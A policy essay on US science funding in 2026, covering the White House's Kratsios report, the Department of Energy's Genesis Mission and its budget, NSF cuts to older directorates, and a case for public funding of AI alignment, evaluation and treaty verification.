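When Vannevar Bush wrote his 1945 report, the government was the main funder of American research, but companies now spend far more. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), which the White House published in July, puts company spending on research and development at about $700 billion a year. The federal portfolio is about $200 billion. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote the report in response to Trump's 2025 letter.

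These totals exaggerate how far companies have replaced the government, because most company research money has traditionally gone to late-stage product development. But companies have also moved into basic research, and Kratsios finds that their funding for it now rivals the federal government's.

The gap is widest in AI. American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025, which Kratsios says is more than the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost together. The Congressional Research Service put their combined cost at $120 billion in 2008 dollars, so he is right even after later inflation. Training the largest models requires chips and buildings, though these are not research themselves, and no research agency could afford to buy as much as companies are buying.

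### What the White House concludes

Kratsios thinks the government should still pay for research whose benefits are slow to arrive and widely shared, and organise efforts too large for any one institution. He mainly wants to change how agencies choose projects. They would give long grants to promising people, make some decisions within weeks, and let a single reviewer use a "golden ticket" to back a proposal the rest of the panel disliked. They would also run controlled experiments on their own methods to find out which work. He also wants some very large missions, and cites Apollo and the Human Genome Project as models.

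His chapter on AI makes five recommendations, all about using AI to do science and none about alignment. He warns that AI could make each researcher more productive without making science advance faster, because it would be easy to flood journals and funding agencies with papers and proposals that nobody has time to check. Experiments also take time. If a laboratory spends ten months growing and measuring cells and two months analysing the results, making the analysis instant would let it do only 20 percent more studies a year.

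Critics object to several parts of the plan. Donovan points out that companies favour early-stage research close to their commercial aims, so the $700 billion should be read with caution. The plan would also give political appointees more power to block grants they disagree with, although Bush had wanted to protect researchers from such control. In April 2026 the White House dismissed every member of the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) argues that their staggered six-year terms existed to stop any one administration from taking over the agency.

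The budget is the most serious problem. *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that the president's request for 2027 would cut the NSF's research budget by more than half. Many of Kratsios's ideas for choosing projects are worth testing and would be cheap to test. But a ten-year grant depends on the agency being able to pay for the tenth year, and researchers who have watched an administration try to halve the budget have little reason to count on that.

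### The Genesis Mission

The largest AI programme that Kratsios recommends is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order required the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, AI systems, scientific instruments and data into one platform. The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Two of the department's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as parts of the Manhattan Project. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, runs the mission.

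The department announced $320 million for AI projects that December, mostly at its own laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In February 2026 it published a list of 26 challenges, including speeding up fusion energy, predicting water supplies and digitising old nuclear records. It then opened a competition worth about $294 million. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, the planned awards were $500,000 to $750,000 for a first phase and $6 million to $15 million over three years for larger teams.

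In July the department chose 278 projects. The American Institute of Physics counted 342 institutions taking part, including 142 universities and 157 companies. One award, for AI in nuclear energy, was worth $60 million, about a fifth of the total funding, so the other 277 projects received less than $900,000 each on average. Gil also expanded the list of challenges to 33, according to ANS's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). Further awards in October brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

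The headline figures are much larger. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis by July, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The Defense Department accounted for about $1.5 billion of this, most of it from a 2027 budget that Congress had not yet passed. Companies had pledged another $2.5 billion by November in computing time, access to AI models and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Not all of these pledges represent extra research, because an agency can count work it was already planning and a company can value its computing time at its normal price.

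Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would have coordinated the Department of Energy's work on Genesis. Most of the money would have supported three AI supercomputers, and it would have come from funds Congress had already voted for hydrogen energy (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). In November the Senate's appropriations committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. By late that month Congress had not agreed on a budget for 2027, and a stopgap law was keeping the department's funding at its 2026 level until midnight on 11 December.

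Gil told Wilkinson that Genesis would take ten years and could not succeed on the intended scale "without Congress making it their own". A delay of a few months matters little to a programme that long, but a laboratory cannot hire people for a decade on the basis of a stopgap law.

### Is Genesis a crash programme?

The executive order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project in urgency. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, replies that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". It also points out that the department took most of the challenges from work its laboratories were already doing. IFP supports Genesis, but wants the department to choose a handful of goals that Congress can check, such as halving the running costs of nuclear reactors.

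Genesis lacks most features of a crash programme. Gil has a title and a platform, but he cannot order other agencies to contribute, whereas Groves could order materials for the bomb. All the federal pledges together come to about $5 billion, while matching Apollo's share of GDP in its peak year would cost about $120 billion a year. Genesis's ten-year schedule is closer to sustained funding than to a crash programme, but its budget is not predictable.

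The main goal, doubling scientific productivity in ten years, is also hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure it. Counting papers would make success easy and almost meaningless, since AI can help write them. Measuring results is harder and gives less reason for optimism. Kratsios cites a study of computer chips which found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of transistors had risen more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s, meaning their productivity had fallen by about 7 percent a year. Doubling in ten years requires a gain of about 7 percent a year, so in a field like that, AI would first have to offset a decline as steep as the improvement Genesis is meant to bring.

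IFP also points out that a platform for all scientists and a set of tools for 26 particular problems are different products, and that the department may not have enough money to build both well. DARPA had a similar conflict in the 1980s, when it wanted both general advances in machine intelligence and a vehicle that could drive itself by a fixed date.

Despite its name, Genesis is better understood as a large grants programme than as a crash programme, and that may be an advantage. Giving hundreds of teams small awards and expanding the most promising projects is close to what Arrow recommended when nobody knows which approach is best. The programme could still succeed if most of its 297 projects fail at little cost. But the name encourages Congress to expect one spectacular result, so a collection of modest improvements may look like failure.

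### What other research gave up

Genesis may resemble a crash programme in one respect, by displacing other research. IFP found that most of Genesis's money came from the department's regular budget, including that of the Office of Science, the largest American funder of the physical sciences. The Biophysical Society reported in April that the office would redirect about 10 percent of its research budgets to Genesis. That figure seems to refer to research grants, because the $293 million competition equals only about 3.5 percent of the office's $8.4 billion budget.

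*Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (2026), a story by Adrian Cho of the magazine *Science*, reports that every physicist he spoke to already expected their programmes to have to help pay for Genesis. One of them, Young-Kee Kim of the University of Chicago, attributed the merger itself to a more practical problem, that the department had lost too many staff to keep running the two programmes separately.

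A loss of 10 percent falls unevenly. Most grants run for several years, so an agency usually finds money for a new priority by making fewer new awards. If a third of its grants end each year, taking 10 percent of the total budget from new awards cuts them by 30 percent. Large machines make the problem worse. According to Stephenson's *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report* (2026), only 24 percent of the department's $866 million nuclear physics budget goes to research, and much of the rest pays for construction and running accelerators. Taking 5 percent of that total budget entirely from research would cut research by about a fifth.

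Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The disagreement may partly be about what counts as diverting. If money from the nuclear physics budget pays for an AI project in nuclear physics, Gil can say that the money stayed in the field, but a physicist whose grant ended to make room for that project can say that she lost it. Department officials have said that some of the money may return to the same fields through later awards. The department could settle much of the argument by publishing, for each field, how many grants it made before and after Genesis began, and how many of the new ones required AI.

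The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request makes the researchers' fears easier to understand. The department describes Genesis as a primary focus of its Office of Science but asks for $1.1 billion less for the office. It would also cut research in mathematics and computing, on which future AI might depend. Congress seems unlikely to agree to all of this. The House committee proposed a 1 percent increase for the office, according to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026).

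The clearest evidence of displacement comes from the NSF, because Congress gave its research account the same amount in 2026 as in 2024, about $7.2 billion. In *IMHO*, science policy writer Joel Widder (2026) finds that spending by the NSF's newest directorate, for technology, innovation and partnerships, rose 46 percent, from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16 percent. The social sciences lost 40 percent, biology 27 percent and engineering 17 percent.

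Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, but all six did, including the computing directorate, which pays for much of the AI research in American universities. The technology directorate gained only about a third of what the others lost. Most of the rest went to polar research, administration and programmes that cross several fields. The technology directorate also supports much more than AI, and in 2025 the law required it to spend 41 percent of its budget on small businesses. Widder's figures therefore show a shift away from the older disciplines, but only partly towards AI.

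Agency staff suspected that some of the money would go to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion NSF programme for independent research teams that Kratsios praises in his report. Congress had not included X-Labs in the 2026 budget. The NSF has not explained the cuts. In June, managers in one unit received a memo saying that their budget had fallen by 30 percent and asking them to withdraw awards they had already recommended. It also said, "Please do not communicate anything to PIs" (the scientists who lead the projects).

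In 2022 Congress authorised $81 billion for the NSF over five years, with $20 billion for the new technology directorate and $61 billion for everything else, so the directorate was not meant to grow at the others' expense. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress later provided much less. For 2026 it provided $8.75 billion of the $17.8 billion it had authorised. The new directorate survived, which left less money for the older ones. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reports that for 2027 the House committee wanted to cut the NSF's budget by 20 percent, while the Senate's draft would raise it slightly.

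### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

After adjusting for lower Chinese prices, Kratsios finds that China's total research spending now equals America's by some measures. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee published its recommendations for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. It called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several technologies, including chips, machine tools and basic software. The Party applied this crash-programme language to technologies that China has trouble buying abroad, but for AI it mainly wanted wider use across the economy, along with better theory and more computing power. It also wanted basic research to receive a larger share of total research spending.

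The European Union has concentrated on computing. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 proposed raising €20 billion from public and private sources for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A separate strategy that October set aside €600 million to give scientists access to computing power. These sums are large for a research budget, but €20 billion is a small fraction of what American companies committed in one year.

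In January 2025 the United Kingdom also set a goal of expanding its public research computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started an international fund for alignment research with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with money from companies, charities and other governments. This is far less than the sums for computing, but few governments had put any money into alignment research.

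None of these plans sets a date for building AGI. Each government is trying to supply what it thinks its economy lacks, which is a better starting point than trying to outspend the companies.

### Where public money would add most

Nelson and Arrow's argument about markets is a reason to ask first whether companies would do the work without public money. The answer varies a good deal among the main candidates for funding.

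| Candidate | Would companies pay for it? | Time to useful results | Which views support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and evaluation | In part | Months for tests, unknown for alignment | All three |
| Verification of agreements | Very little | Several years | Mainly opponents of racing |
| Shared computing | Yes, for their own use | One to three years | Crash programme, steady funding |
| Shared data | Rarely, if others can use it | Years to decades | Mainly steady funding |
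| Training | In part | Months for courses, five years or more for doctorates | Crash programme, steady funding |
| Basic science outside AI | Rarely | Eight years or more | Mainly steady funding |

**Alignment and evaluation.** Companies already fund a lot of alignment research, because customers won't buy an assistant that ignores their instructions. They have less reason to fund a test that could delay their product or a method that would mostly help their competitors. They also have little reason to study problems that may appear only in systems much more capable than the ones they sell. Public money would add most in these areas and in funding evaluators whose income doesn't depend on a company.

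Supporters of all three views have reason to want this research. Someone who wants the United States to be the first to build AGI needs to be able to control it, and someone who wants to slow down needs to know when it would be safe to continue. Opponents of racing legitimately worry that making AI more reliable also makes it more profitable and could speed up the race. Evaluation carries less of this risk than research that directly improves a product, but it is useful only if somebody will act on a bad result.

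A $300 million fund for AI safety research, roughly the size of the first Genesis competition, would equal only 0.15 percent of the federal research portfolio. It could pay for 400 grants of $750,000. There are probably too few experienced alignment researchers to lead 400 good projects, so the fund should grow over several years. Gradual growth would also avoid the boom and slump that followed the doubling of the medical research budget. Researchers would need access to advanced models too. Companies have already promised this access to Genesis, and the government could ask for the same for safety research.

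Verification is one of the clearest cases for public money, because companies have almost no customers for tools that check whether a state is keeping an agreement. Chipmakers may develop some of these tools to track stolen or smuggled chips, but they gain nothing from helping an inspector measure how a rival's data centre is using its equipment.

The Cold War offers an encouraging example. In the late 1950s, talks on banning nuclear tests ran into difficulty partly because nobody could reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The US government then paid for extensive earthquake research and a network of about 120 recording stations around the world. In 1974 the two superpowers signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The network also gave geologists some of their best evidence that the Earth's crust is made of moving plates, so the research would have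 been worthwhile even without a treaty.

Governments may not have that much time with AI. If engineers needed two years to add a checking feature to new chips, and data centres replaced a quarter of their chips every year, about half the chips would have the feature after four years and nearly all only after six. Work that began after two governments had agreed to slow down would therefore be too late. Inspectors could test other methods sooner, such as comparing a data centre's electricity use with its declared work. Supporters of a crash programme should also want verification research, though they do not usually ask for it, because the same tools would help show whether China has committed its chips to one secret project.

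**Shared computing and data.** Governments can waste a lot of money trying to keep up with companies in computing. The $1.2 billion the White House requested was about 0.3 percent of what American companies committed to AI infrastructure in 2025, and any chips it bought would be outdated within a few years. Universities need computing power for research that companies neglect, including independent safety research, but an agency could usually buy time on existing machines for less than it would cost to build its own. A public machine makes more sense for secret work or for simulations that need a different design.

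Data can stay useful for much longer. In the early 1970s, Brookhaven National Laboratory began a public collection of the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and scientists worldwide kept adding to it. About fifty years later, Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, a program that predicts these structures and won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize. No company could have planned on waiting that long, and a private collection would probably have been much smaller because scientists would have had less reason to contribute. Much of the data that the Department of Energy already owns isn't ready to train an AI system, and Gil says that preparing it will take a huge amount of work. This unglamorous work suits public funding better than building another general-purpose model does. The department would still need to withhold some data, such as records that could help someone build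 a weapon.

Companies train their own staff, but they fund fewer doctorates than the country needs because new graduates can take jobs with competitors. In 2026 the NSF awarded 2,599 graduate fellowships, the most in its history, and a late group of 500 leaned towards AI and quantum research. A fellowship pays the student but doesn't fund the laboratory or the jobs that follow, so its value depends on the rest of the budget, and the NSF was cutting grants in the same year.

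A doctorate started in 2027 will produce few results before the early 2030s. By then AI may be doing much of the work the student trained for, though nobody knows which parts. Teaching scientists who already know a field to use and check AI is safer and takes months. Genesis is meant to do this for tens of thousands of people. The United States could also admit more trained researchers from abroad, which would be faster than any new degree. Kratsios would rather rely less on foreign students. In 2024 they made up about half of the new doctoral graduates in computer science and mathematics who had firm plans for their next job. His security concerns are reasonable in some fields, but the United States cannot easily replace half of these new specialists if it wants to move quickly.

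Governments should keep funding basic science outside AI that depends on telescopes, accelerators, long-term field measurements or living cells, because AI cannot analyse observations that nobody has made. Better AI should make good measurements more valuable. If an instrument takes eight years to build, a government that waits for more powerful AI before starting will then have to wait another eight years for the instrument's data. Postponing research until AI can do it more cheaply could be right for work that consists mostly of calculation.

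IFP gives the same advice about Genesis, which is to keep paying for small, early ideas from laboratories and universities instead of making everything serve the 26 challenges. Supporters of a crash programme are the least likely to agree, because almost none of this research would help anyone reach AGI first. They would be right if winning that race mattered more than everything else and extra public money could decide the outcome. The second condition is hard to meet when companies are already committing hundreds of billions of dollars.

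If new money is scarce, verification, independent evaluation and the kinds of alignment research that companies neglect should come first. They are cheap, companies will not pay for enough of them, and they may be needed soon. A billion dollars a year for all three would be about half a percent of federal research spending. Congress would need to add that billion to existing research spending and say so in the law itself, because the NSF's older directorates lost far more than 5 percent despite Congress's instructions. Otherwise an agency is likely to find the money by not renewing grants in fields such as physics or biology.
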